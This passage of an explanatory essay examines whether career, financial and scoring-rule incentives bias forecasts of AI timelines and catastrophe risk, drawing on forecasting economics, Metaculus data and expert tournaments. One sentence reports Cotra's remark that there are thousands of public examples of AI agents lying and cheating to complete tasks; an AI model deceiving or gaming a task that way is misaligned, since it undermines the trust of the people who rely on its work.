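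The professor says 2042, although the midpoint of the professor's belief is 2037. Moving the date slightly later than 2042 has a 25 percent chance of reducing the penalty by three units per year and a 75 percent chance of raising it by one, so on average the professor gains nothing by moving it. A founder with the same belief and the opposite penalties would say 2032.

AI researchers have their own memory of false alarms. In the "AI winters", funders withdrew after promises had failed. One of Taylor's readers wrote in 2019 that long timelines were the dominant view in the field and that researchers associated short ones with hype. Many feared that the field would lose credibility and money when the hype collapsed, especially those who had lived through a winter. Even some people with a commercial reason to predict fast progress expressed doubt. In December 2018 Demis Hassabis, who ran the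 AI company DeepMind, was saying that AGI was nowhere close.

Some people who think AI could kill everyone share this fear. One well-known safety writer said he shook his head at the title "AI 2027" because he thought its authors were giving up credibility they would need when 2027 came. Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have changed the title if the writer had objected before publication.

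### Staying near the consensus and keeping quiet

A forecaster who is wrong along with everyone else is less likely to be singled out, and economists have formal models of the herding that results. Herding keeps forecasts near the consensus, so it favours late dates only when the consensus is late, as it was for AI for a long time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT, predicting human-level AI before 2050 was a bold claim that needed strong evidence. One 2016 post used 8,500 words to defend a 10 percent chance by 2036.

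In 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated how much computation transformative AI would need by comparing it with the human brain, the genome and evolution. Her median date was around 2050, and she later moved it earlier. One critic suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed her answer in advance, and that if one input had given a date that seemed too early, she would have adjusted the others. He offered the same explanation for Joe Carlsmith's report, which put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at only 5 percent. Both Cotra and Carlsmith later revised their estimates in the direction that opinion around them was moving, even before ChatGPT.

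A defender answered that Cotra's main mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms were improving, and that only one study of this existed when she wrote. That left her little room to choose a more convenient figure, though she admitted rounding it down. The critic replied that none of the about five changes listed in her later revision was simply a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, so she had had other ways to reach an earlier date. He also conceded that his hypothesis was worryingly hard to falsify. The exchange shows that a cautious answer was available and socially comfortable, but it does not show that Cotra gave that answer because it was comfortable.

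Suspicions that AI researchers privately expect AGI soon but say otherwise are much more common than accounts of researchers who did so. The discussion of Taylor's post suggests a motive unrelated to careers. Someone who expects AGI soon because two existing techniques would combine well may keep quiet, since publishing the reason could help somebody build it. People who expect AGI late don't have this worry, so arguments for long timelines would be over-represented in print. Another participant pointed out that forecasters can publish their probabilities and say how much they depend on undisclosed reasons. That would remove most of the distortion in the dates, but readers would have to take the reasons on trust.

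The social penalties can also reverse, and among some people in the debate a late date is now the embarrassing one. A participant in a later argument complained that a prominent critic kept treating people who had believed in a 2050 date as fools, before anyone could know they were wrong.

### Who gains when people expect slow change

Climate science offers a documented case of an industry discouraging alarming conclusions. The IPCC's 1995 report was the first to attribute warming definitively to human activity, and Harris told Brysse and colleagues that industry then "absolutely vilified" Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter. Harris thought the example had made later authors much more cautious. If so, an industry can make forecasts milder without paying anyone.

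An AI company facing regulation also has an interest in long timelines, because officials who believe dangerous systems are twenty years away have less reason to pass rules now. The same company may want investors to expect rapid progress. If these interests shape its forecasts, its lobbyists should describe slower progress to legislators than its executives describe to shareholders. Researchers could check this by comparing testimony with investor calls from the same quarter.

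Professions facing automation have mixed interests too. A professional body that predicts rapid automation may discourage the students whose fees support it, and its members would have to accept that their training was losing value. But a profession that wants legal protection from machines benefits from describing the threat as urgent. Critics who sell scepticism to subscribers risk losing readers when they concede that the technology has improved. These interests are plausible, but the argument, unlike the climate case, still lacks testimony from forecasters that pressure changed what their colleagues wrote.

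### Numbers without a validated method

The best-developed argument for caution is about forecasts of catastrophe rather than capability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They start from the political premise that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that does not depend on controversial beliefs. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead. When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they wrote that current estimates were no more rigorous.

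A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does, or from a theory. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no similar theory covers technological progress and government. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

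Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot settle who is right. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1 percent and so may overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the two forecast separate sets of events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the Brier score ranks the better one first. This is because they differ on only 1 percent of events, and on those the squared gap between their probabilities is at most 0.0001, which is tiny compared with the variation due to luck. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone could resolve about catastrophes.

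The essay also gives reasons to expect estimates that are too high. One is selection bias, and another is that a high estimate can signal commitment in the safety community. The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, adds upward pressure because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that happens. A forecaster who is unsure between several small numbers may choose a larger one to be safe. But nobody will collect a score after human extinction, and the essay concedes that forecasters may not respond to this incentive.

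In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find these less persuasive than the reasons for overestimating it, and say that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a sound rule for legislators, but listing pressures in only one direction cannot show which way the estimates lean overall. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

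The argument gives little support to long timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects, because these happen often enough to show who predicts them well. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, extends the point to policy, arguing that probabilities, unlike vague warnings, let outsiders track who has been right about AI.

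### Where Cotra agrees and where she does not

Cotra has more sympathy for this critique than most people who share her level of concern. She fears that if governments relied less on established science, the result would more likely be vaccine bans and other harmful crankery than thoughtful AI regulation. But she strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk, and thinks that conservative rules of evidence for AI have a serious chance of getting people killed.

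Her main reason is that evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to test tools from late 2025, the study design failed because programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on to avoid the risk of having to do their normal work without AI. The earlier result was scientifically sound, but anyone who relied on it a year later would have been using evidence about obsolete tools.

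Cotra still thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing in time to support serious technical standards, though she does not say how good a chance. Researchers no longer have to debate whether anyone will build AI agents or connect them to the internet, and they have thousands of public examples of agents lying and cheating to complete tasks. Rapid progress also keeps giving them things to test, which she thinks makes agreement easier in some ways than it was for tobacco or climate change.

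### Are strict standards a bias or a defence?

Strict standards protect against the pressures towards short timelines as well as other biases. Cotra notes that anyone can check whether a researcher announced a method in advance and whether others can reproduce the result, which is easier than verifying the researcher's personal virtue. A founder's hunch about 2028 fails both checks, whatever the founder's motives.

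The standards create a bias when people read "not established" as "unlikely". The 2007 sea-level range came with caveats about ice flow, but a planner who copied only the 0.59-metre figure into a flood map would have treated the unknown contribution from ice flow as small. An official who hears that no validated method gives the probability of an AI catastrophe can make the same mistake by planning as though the probability were zero.

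The effect of a standard of evidence also depends on which claims have to meet it. Scientists normally treat existing knowledge as correct until someone overturns it. That works well in a stable field, but in one where last year's measurements go out of date, "AI will stay roughly as it is" is itself a bold forecast. Under a neutral standard, someone who predicts AGI in thirty years would need as much evidence as someone who predicts it in three.

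Planners can also act before the evidence is strong enough to justify belief. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* argues that uncertainty about how dangerous three or four degrees of warming would be is reason enough to cut emissions, just as people insure against losses they don't expect. Scientists who accept this have less need to shade their estimates in either direction, because they can call for precautions without sounding certain. Narayanan and Kapoor would act on such uncertainty only through policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. They and people who are more worried about AI still disagree about burdensome restrictions, such as limits on publishing models openly, which would most hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models.

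### Evidence that would separate the two views

Researchers could ask the same people for a timeline twice, once by name and once anonymously. The anonymous dates should be earlier if professional caution is the stronger pressure, and later if careers and money reward short timelines. AI Impacts found that survey medians were somewhat later than public statements. This is evidence against many people hiding short timelines, but it is weak because different people gave the two sets of answers. One of Taylor's critics proposed the more direct method of asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

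Organisers of existing surveys may already have data that would show whether people with unusual forecasts prefer to keep them private. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees when AGI would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and the median answer was 2033. They published only the responses of 59 people who had agreed to share them. If others answered but refused to share their responses, the organisers could compare the two groups. Neither this comparison nor an anonymous survey would detect motivated reasoning, since forecasters who sincerely believe a biased forecast would give the same answer in private.

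Changes of employer could reveal motivated reasoning, but moves from universities to AI companies are hard to interpret. When a professor joins a company and starts predicting AGI sooner, the company may be rewarding early dates, the university may have been punishing them, or the professor may have seen unreleased models. People who leave a company and sell their shares are more informative, because they keep what they learned but no longer have a financial stake. If they start predicting later dates within a few months, the company's incentives were probably making their forecasts earlier. Researchers would need to compare them with colleagues who stayed, since new models can change everyone's timeline at once.

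## Whether forecasters change their answers when rewards change

Few people were recording AI researchers' timelines when those researchers changed jobs or sold their shares, but finance has better records. Stock analysts regularly forecast company earnings, economists forecast growth every year, and the true figures follow within months, so researchers can check who erred, in which direction, and what happened to the forecaster's career. On public forecasting platforms, the same people also answered hundreds of questions under slightly different rewards.

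### Staying near the crowd or standing out

In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compare forecasters who want to look well informed with forecasters who want to win a contest. Suppose a forecaster wants to look well informed. Public information points to 2040 for some AI milestone, and her own equally reliable evidence points to 2030, so her honest forecast is 2035. Listeners who assume she is honest can infer from that forecast that her evidence pointed to 2030. But she expects the milestone in 2035, so she expects that evidence to prove five years too early. She would look better informed if listeners thought her evidence had pointed to 2035. An honest forecaster with such evidence would have said 2037 or 2038, halfway between 2035 and 2040, so she says that instead.

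Listeners who understand this motive will stop taking her forecasts at face value. In the model, she can then convince them only that her evidence suggests an earlier or later date than the consensus, not how much earlier or later. The forecast no longer misleads them, but they don't learn everything she knows.

A contest in which everyone who names the right year shares a single prize has the opposite effect. It pushes forecasts further apart than the forecasters' beliefs. A forecaster might give 2035 a 20 percent chance and 2032 a 15 percent chance, and expect ten rivals to name 2035 and four to name 2032. Naming 2035 would win her an average of 1.8 percent of the prize (0.20/11), while naming 2032 would win her 3 percent (0.15/5). She would therefore name 2032, even though she thinks 2035 is more likely.

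A contest favours early dates only when the consensus is later than the forecaster's own evidence suggests, whereas herding does so only when the consensus is earlier. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, put both motives into one model and find that the resulting errors average out to zero. Forecasts lean in one direction only when they add a reward for forecasting high or low. So herding and contests could explain why AI timelines bunch together or scatter, but a general lean towards early dates needs another cause.

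In a laboratory, researchers can vary the motive directly. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had people report on an uncertain outcome to evaluators who judged how well informed they were. Reporters were more likely to tell the truth when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, because matching a shared expectation does less to protect a reporter's reputation when that expectation is weak. They were also more truthful when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth. The experiment produced two patterns that standard theory predicts less well, so the model is at best a partial account of how people behave.

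Economists seem to exaggerate more than they herd. Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that Business Week collected between 1972 and 2004. They estimated that a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have given private information 13 percent of the weight and public information the rest. The forecasters actually gave private information 27 percent. Marinovic and colleagues conclude that competition mattered more than the wish to look well informed, but concede that overconfidence would produce the same result, because forecasters who trust their own models too much would stray from the consensus without any incentive to. Two other studies found that stock analysts exaggerate in their earnings forecasts, while a third found signs of herding in their recommendations to buy or sell.

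Researchers have already compared named with anonymous forecasts in economics, and the same test would be useful for AI timelines. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs a survey that identifies economists only by code numbers, so they can't claim credit for a good forecast or suffer for a bad one. If public competition causes exaggeration, these anonymous forecasts should be closer together than forecasts published under economists' names. Marinovic and colleagues found that they were further apart. But people in the industry told them that economists often send the survey the same forecast they have already prepared for publication. An anonymous survey of AI researchers could fail in the same way, because someone who has publicly predicted 2029 will probably give the same answer anonymously.

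### What employers reward

Analysts at the start of their careers have the most reason to stay near the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Even after allowing for accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus. As those risks would suggest, they stayed closer to the consensus than experienced analysts did.

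Economists show a similar pattern. According to Marinovic and colleagues, Owen Lamont found in 2002 that older and more established economists made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. Experienced forecasters may be surer of their own ability, or they may have less to lose. If AI forecasters behave similarly, the most famous sceptics and enthusiasts should hold the most extreme views. However, a study of stock analysts found that bold forecasts were more accurate than forecasts near the consensus, perhaps because bold analysts had evidence that others lacked.

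Comparisons between age groups can mislead because firms dismiss some junior analysts, and those who survive may have been different from the start. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, reduce this problem by following analysts through a single round of competition, using data from 1991 to 2007. The analysts were competing for places on a list of star analysts and for rewards inside their own firms. Those who were behind partway through were more likely than those who were ahead to make bolder forecasts afterward. The effect was stronger when less time remained and among inexperienced analysts, whom employers punish most for boldness. An analyst who is already losing has less to fear from a bold forecast that fails. An AI start-up that needs a spectacular claim to raise its next round of money may be in a similar position, although data on analysts cannot show how its founders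 behave.

While those studies concern distance from the consensus, Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, looked for a reward for leaning in one direction. They followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They could not see salaries, so they counted moves to and from the ten most prestigious houses, where pay was much higher. For analysts with at least three years' experience, they measured how accurate past forecasts had been and how often those forecasts exceeded the consensus.

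Accuracy helped analysts' careers. The least accurate analysts were 62 percent more likely than others to move down to a less prestigious house, and the most accurate were 52 percent more likely to move up to a more prestigious one. Optimism also helped, even after Hong and Kubik controlled for accuracy. The most optimistic tenth, whose forecasts exceeded the consensus about 65 percent of the time or more, were 90 percent more likely to move up and 38 percent less likely to move down. Fewer than 3 percent of experienced analysts at the less prestigious houses moved up in an average year, so a 90 percent increase raises the chance to roughly 5 percent.

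Brokerage houses had a reason to value optimists, who helped them sell newly listed shares and earn trading commissions. Press reports described an example at Merrill Lynch. The technology analyst Jonathan Cohen, who relied on valuation models and could not accept companies' own projections, left the firm, and it hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow them. When analysts covered companies that their own house had brought to the stock market, poor accuracy hurt their careers less and optimism helped them more. Hong and Kubik also conclude that accuracy mattered less and optimism more in the share boom of the late 1990s. These comparisons are statistically weak, and the estimated change in the value of optimism during the boom could be due to chance.

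The study shows what employers rewarded, but not that any analyst raised a forecast to earn the reward, because the top houses may have hired people who were already optimistic. Mergers between brokerage houses offer better evidence, since they change how many analysts compete to cover a company and the analysts do not choose the timing. Marinovic and colleagues report that Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) used such mergers and found that bias tends to fall as competition rises. This is hard to explain by the analysts' temperaments alone.

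Like brokerage houses, AI companies gain when investors are optimistic, but their forecasters face less discipline. An analyst who exaggerates this year's earnings will look wrong within months, and the career data suggest that this hurts them professionally. If a researcher predicts that AI will reach some milestone by 2035, the prediction can't be proved wrong until 2035 has passed, though it could come true as early as next year.

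### Why an early payoff raises a forecast

Hoga and Lehmann show that this asymmetry can distort a forecast even when the forecaster has no stake in the outcome and faces a proper scoring rule. Preferring rewards now to rewards later is enough to make a forecaster inflate forecasts for events that can happen early, which is called the time preference effect.

Let p be the forecaster's true belief that an event will happen before a deadline, and let q be the part of that probability that falls early. A reward that comes early is worth 1 + r times as much as the same reward at the deadline. The forecaster reports a probability G and pays a squared penalty, as under the Brier score. If the event happens early, the penalty is (1 − G)², but it counts 1 + r times. If the event happens late, the penalty is (1 − G)² and counts once. If the event does not happen, the penalty is G², and it also counts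 once, because nobody can be sure of the answer before the deadline. The expected penalty is therefore

q(1 + r)(1 − G)² + (p − q)(1 − G)² + (1 − p)G² = (p + qr)(1 − G)² + (1 − p)G².

The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero, which means (p + qr)(1 − G) = (1 − p)G. Solving for G gives

G = (p + qr) / (1 + qr).

With p = 0.3, q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the product qr is 0.1 and the best report is 0.4/1.1, or 36.4 percent. The forecaster treats the early cases as if they were 1.5 times as likely, because 1.5 times as much depends on them. If r or q is zero, the best report is the honest one, p. The logarithmic score leads to the same formula, so switching to another proper scoring rule does not help.

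The distortion runs the other way when the question asks whether the event will not happen before the deadline. A forecaster who believes there is a 70 percent chance that it will not happen does best by reporting 63.6 percent. Some questions can be settled early with either a yes or a no. Whether a particular manager will become the next chief executive, for example, could become clear early if the company makes the appointment, or if the manager dies or the company collapses. The distortion then depends on which early answer is more likely.

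For forecasts of dates, the same reasoning applies to every possible date at once. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and discounts future rewards at 10 percent a year. With continuous compounding, a reward t years away is worth e^(−0.1t) as much as one today. Hoga and Lehmann prove that, under a standard scoring rule for dates, the forecaster should report the following probability that the milestone will arrive within t years:

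G(t) = (1 − e^(−0.1t)) / (1 − e^(−1)).

The honest median is 5 years. The reported median is the t at which G(t) = 0.5, which requires e^(−0.1t) = 1 − 0.5(1 − e^(−1)) = 0.684, so t is about 3.8 years. A more impatient forecaster would report a median even further below 5 years.

| Years from now | Honest probability that the milestone has arrived | Best report, discounting at 10% a year | Best report, discounting at 20% a year |
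|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 21% |
| 3 | 30% | 41% | 52% |
| 5 | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| 8 | 80% | 87% | 92% |

The distortion grows with the horizon. If the forecaster thought the milestone equally likely at any time in the next fifty years, the honest median would be 25 years. A forecaster who cared only about the score, discounted at 10 percent a year, would instead report a median just under 7 years. Hoga and Lehmann expect real forecasters to distort their forecasts less, because most people like to be honest and many never notice that they could gain by doing otherwise.

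Public attention can have the same effect on a perfectly patient forecaster. In 2017, Lerch and colleagues described what they called the forecaster's dilemma, which Hoga and Lehmann point out has the same structure. After the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, people went back to see who had predicted them, but few people check old predictions of disaster after a quiet year. Suppose a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, and one forecaster always says 5 percent while another always says 90 percent. Over many years, the first has an average Brier score of 0.05 and the second 0.77, where lower is better. But if people look only at the years in which disaster struck, the first scores 0.90 and the second 0.01, so the second looks like the better forecaster.

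The dilemma exists in a milder form whenever disasters attract more attention than quiet years. If people pay ten times as much attention to a forecast after a disaster, a forecaster who wants to impress them should say 34 percent when the true chance is 5 percent. This could affect forecasts of AI emergencies, since journalists look for whoever predicted a serious incident after it happens. But some forecasters also attract attention when nothing happens. Critics accused NASA of crying wolf within months of its 1992 warning about an Arctic ozone hole, and such criticism is an incentive to understate the risk. The dilemma probably inflates the forecasts of commentators, whose failed warnings people forget, more than those of official bodies.

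### A test on Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann tested for the time preference effect on Metaculus, where forecasters earn reputation points soon after the answer to a question becomes clear. If a question asks who will control the Senate after an election, everyone waits for the same date. If it asks whether Emmanuel Macron will dissolve the French parliament before his term ends, forecasters who say "yes" can collect their points soon after he does, but those who say "no" have to wait until the term is over. Impatient forecasters should therefore overestimate the probability of events that can happen early, but not of events with fixed dates.

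The data covered 2,005 yes-or-no questions up to August 2024, which Hoga and Lehmann sorted by hand. In 775 of them, the event had a fixed date. In another 798, the event could happen at any time before a deadline, so a "yes" could be known early but a "no" only at the deadline. The main analysis used 202 forecasters who had each made predictions on at least 40 events of both types. When these forecasters gave an event a 25 percent chance, fixed-date events occurred 23.2 percent of the time and events that could happen early occurred 17.1 percent of the time.

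The difference might have come from the subjects of the questions. Elections made up 25 percent of the forecasts on fixed-date events and 3 percent of the others, while technology made up 3 percent and 11 percent. If forecasters overestimate technology for some unrelated reason, the overestimate would look like impatience. Hoga and Lehmann therefore gave more weight to questions whose subject was unusual for their group. For example, if three-quarters of technology questions could resolve early, each of those would get a weight of 4/3 and each fixed-date technology question a weight of 4, so that technology would count equally in both groups. They balanced 80 topics and tags this way.

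The difference might also have arisen because careless forecasters preferred questions that could resolve early. Hoga and Lehmann therefore compared each forecaster's answers on the two types of question and averaged the differences across all 202 forecasters. For events that occurred 30 percent of the time, the average forecaster said 32.9 percent if the date was fixed and 36.4 percent if the event could happen early. (The match with the 36.4 percent in the worked example above is a coincidence.) For events that occurred 70 percent of the time, the figures were about 70 and 79 percent. For events that occurred 10 percent of the time, their estimates imply a gap of about one percentage point.

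Neither control removed the effect. It was also about the same size when Hoga and Lehmann kept only each person's first or last forecast on a question, so it did not come from counting frequent updaters many times. They calculate that forecasts on events that could happen early would have been at least 3.5 percent more accurate if they had been as well calibrated as forecasts on fixed-date events.

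Another 197 events could fail early but succeed only at the end. Germany, for instance, could drop out of the 2018 World Cup at several stages but could win it only in the final. Impatience should have the reverse effect on forecasts of such events, making them too low. On average, these forecasts were lower than forecasts of fixed-date events that occurred equally often, but the pattern was less clear. Most of the questions were about sports and other competitions, and there were too few questions to use the full set of controls.

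### How far the test reaches

The study was observational, since nobody randomly assigned forecasters to early or late rewards. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a cognitive bias tied to events that can happen early would look the same in their main comparison. They think the reversed questions make this unlikely, because a bias should not change direction when the question does. This is a good argument against the idea that people simply prefer high numbers or "yes", but it does not rule out a sincere belief that sudden events are more common than they are. Someone who overestimates the chance of war this year will also underestimate the chance of peace, even without considering when the points will arrive.

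The size of the effect is another reason to doubt that impatience alone explains the gap. The formula moves a report from 32.9 to 36.4 percent only if an early reward is worth at least 17 percent more than a late one. The median forecast horizon was 118 days, and at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a reward received 118 days sooner is worth only about 3 percent more. So either these forecasters were much more impatient than that, or something besides impatience contributed to the gap. Strong impatience is possible, since reputation points mostly provide satisfaction, and people may want that satisfaction immediately. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that a forecaster who cared only about the discounted score would show a larger effect than they measured. That may be true, but it does not show how much of the measured gap was due to impatience.

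The test also contains little direct evidence about AI, which was a topic in only 2 percent of the forecasts on fixed-date events and 3 percent of the others. If the theory is right, impatience should distort AI timelines more than these forecasts, because the waits are much longer. The sample could not include most long-range questions on Metaculus, because they had not resolved by August 2024. Inflating a forecast also does not always make it worse, since some AI forecasts have expected progress too late and a little impatience would have improved them.

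The theory predicts that impatience should affect public AI forecasts more than anonymous surveys, because a commentator who has publicly named a date gains attention as soon as it comes true, while survey respondents gain nothing when a milestone arrives. Public statements should therefore give earlier dates than surveys, and AI Impacts found this in a rough comparison. But selective publication would also produce that gap, so the gap does not show that impatience was the cause. A better test, which could be run as an experiment, would compare the same commentators' answers to questions that differ only in when the reward arrives. Hoga and Lehmann discuss a fixed scoring date as one remedy.

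### Faults in how platforms keep score

People often treat forecasts from platforms and tournaments as a neutral standard for judging those who have a stake in AI. The forecasters usually have no such stake, but the scoring can still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined the rules that Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell used at the time.

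"Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms" proved that the scoring rule at Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell was not proper. In some situations, a forecaster who knew the correct probability could expect a better score by entering a much higher one. Impatience also raises forecasts, so a high forecast on such a platform could come from either impatience or the scoring rule. Metaculus tournaments paid prizes to the top few forecasters, who could improve their chances of winning by distorting their probabilities, as one would expect from Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model.

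Scoring also affects which questions people answer. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.16. Even someone who knows that an event has probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 20 and 80 percent and higher in between. To keep that average, the forecaster should skip every question with a true probability between 20 and 80 percent. Many of the most useful questions about AI are in that range. A good average score may therefore show that a forecaster picked easy questions, unless everyone had to answer the same ones.

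Where a platform adds up points instead of averaging them, forecasters do best by answering every question, even those they know nothing about. The easiest way to do this is to copy the crowd. Lawsen and Sempere, one of whom was among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that a newcomer who only copied the crowd could reach the top 100 within a few months. They also found that at least one of the ten highest-ranked forecasters had done worse per question than the crowd. Copying also slows down the crowd's forecast, because people who copy seldom update their answers. In a field that changes as quickly as AI, a crowd forecast that lags behind the news would give dates that are too late when progress speeds up and too early when it slows down.

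Competition also gives forecasters a reason to withhold evidence or spread false evidence. Sempere and Lawsen found that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open came with no explanation. They did not consider deliberate deception an urgent problem on the platforms, where little money was at stake, but it had already happened on the betting market PredictIt. In 2017, an unknown group called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. One political scientist believed that the group wanted mainly to fool the press and only secondarily to move the market.

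These faults can also affect who counts as an expert forecaster. Good Judgment recruits its superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate past forecasts, from the top 2 percent of Good Judgment Open. If some of them reached the top by choosing their questions well or exploiting the scoring rule, their record overstates how well they would do on a fixed list of questions about AI.

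## Which groups misjudged AI progress, and in which direction

Most recent mistakes in AI forecasts have been predictions that were too late. If careers and money pushed forecasters towards early dates, most should have been too early. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public expected the slowest progress and were furthest off, while AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were the main group to expect progress to be too fast, though Todd thinks they were only a little off. He suggests that anyone who heard "six months" from them and assumed six to eighteen would have done fairly well. The top of that range is three times the leaders' estimate, so "a little" understates how far off they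 could be.

Todd has reason to like the conclusion that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow, because it vindicates him. He has long urged people to prepare for AGI, and the notes to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, list his primer on why AGI could come soon. When he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many people accused him of believing company hype. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one reader asked whether carmakers would exaggerate the speed of future cars to win subsidies. Todd replied that he would neither defer to an industry nor ignore it, and that his argument did not rest on company forecasts. But he also grades his own forecasts as too slow, and he had recorded several of them on an expert panel before the results came in.

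His evidence counts against the simplest incentive story, in which forecasters' interests made the whole field too fast. It does not rule out incentive bias, because a forecaster's signed error has several parts:

signed error = shared surprise + bias + chance.

If AI progress sped up unexpectedly, an unbiased forecaster might predict a milestone three years too late. A founder whose interests moved the forecast two years earlier would be only one year too late, and would look like the better forecaster. If AI had progressed as expected, the founder would have been two years too early. We can therefore learn little about bias from the average error. Comparing groups with different stakes is more useful, provided they faced the same surprise.

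### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

In a 2022 tournament held shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts the same questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI on three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Experts had given the scores that AI reached a probability of 21.4 percent in mathematics, 25 percent in general knowledge and 43.5 percent in reading comprehension, while superforecasters had given 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. In July 2025 AI also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Experts had put the probability of that at 8.6 percent and superforecasters at 2.3 percent.

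Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and bioweapons as well as AI. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Accuracy was also unrelated to forecasters' beliefs about existential risk, so the results cannot show whose estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe to trust.

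The institute's monthly panel made a similar mistake more recently. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. That was about five years ahead of the median forecast, but the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three. Todd gives a higher score of 53 percent by the end of 2025 but doesn't mention the Hard set, so he may be describing different problems. The institute's figure is safer to use because the institute wrote the forecasting question.

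Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most of its members. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, he expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He did better at forecasting the length of programming tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, and Todd expected six. Accounts differ on when AI passed three hours, but Todd puts it in April.

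He blames two errors for his slow forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. On the logarithmic curve he now uses for low scores, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20, but he had treated it like a rise from 10 to 12. Anyone could make these errors, whatever their incentives.

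### What published researchers expected

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. For the latest round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these conferences.

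Survey respondents estimated when there would be a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The median moved twelve years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. New evidence is the obvious explanation, but investment in the field also rose sharply that year, and timing alone cannot separate the effects of the two.

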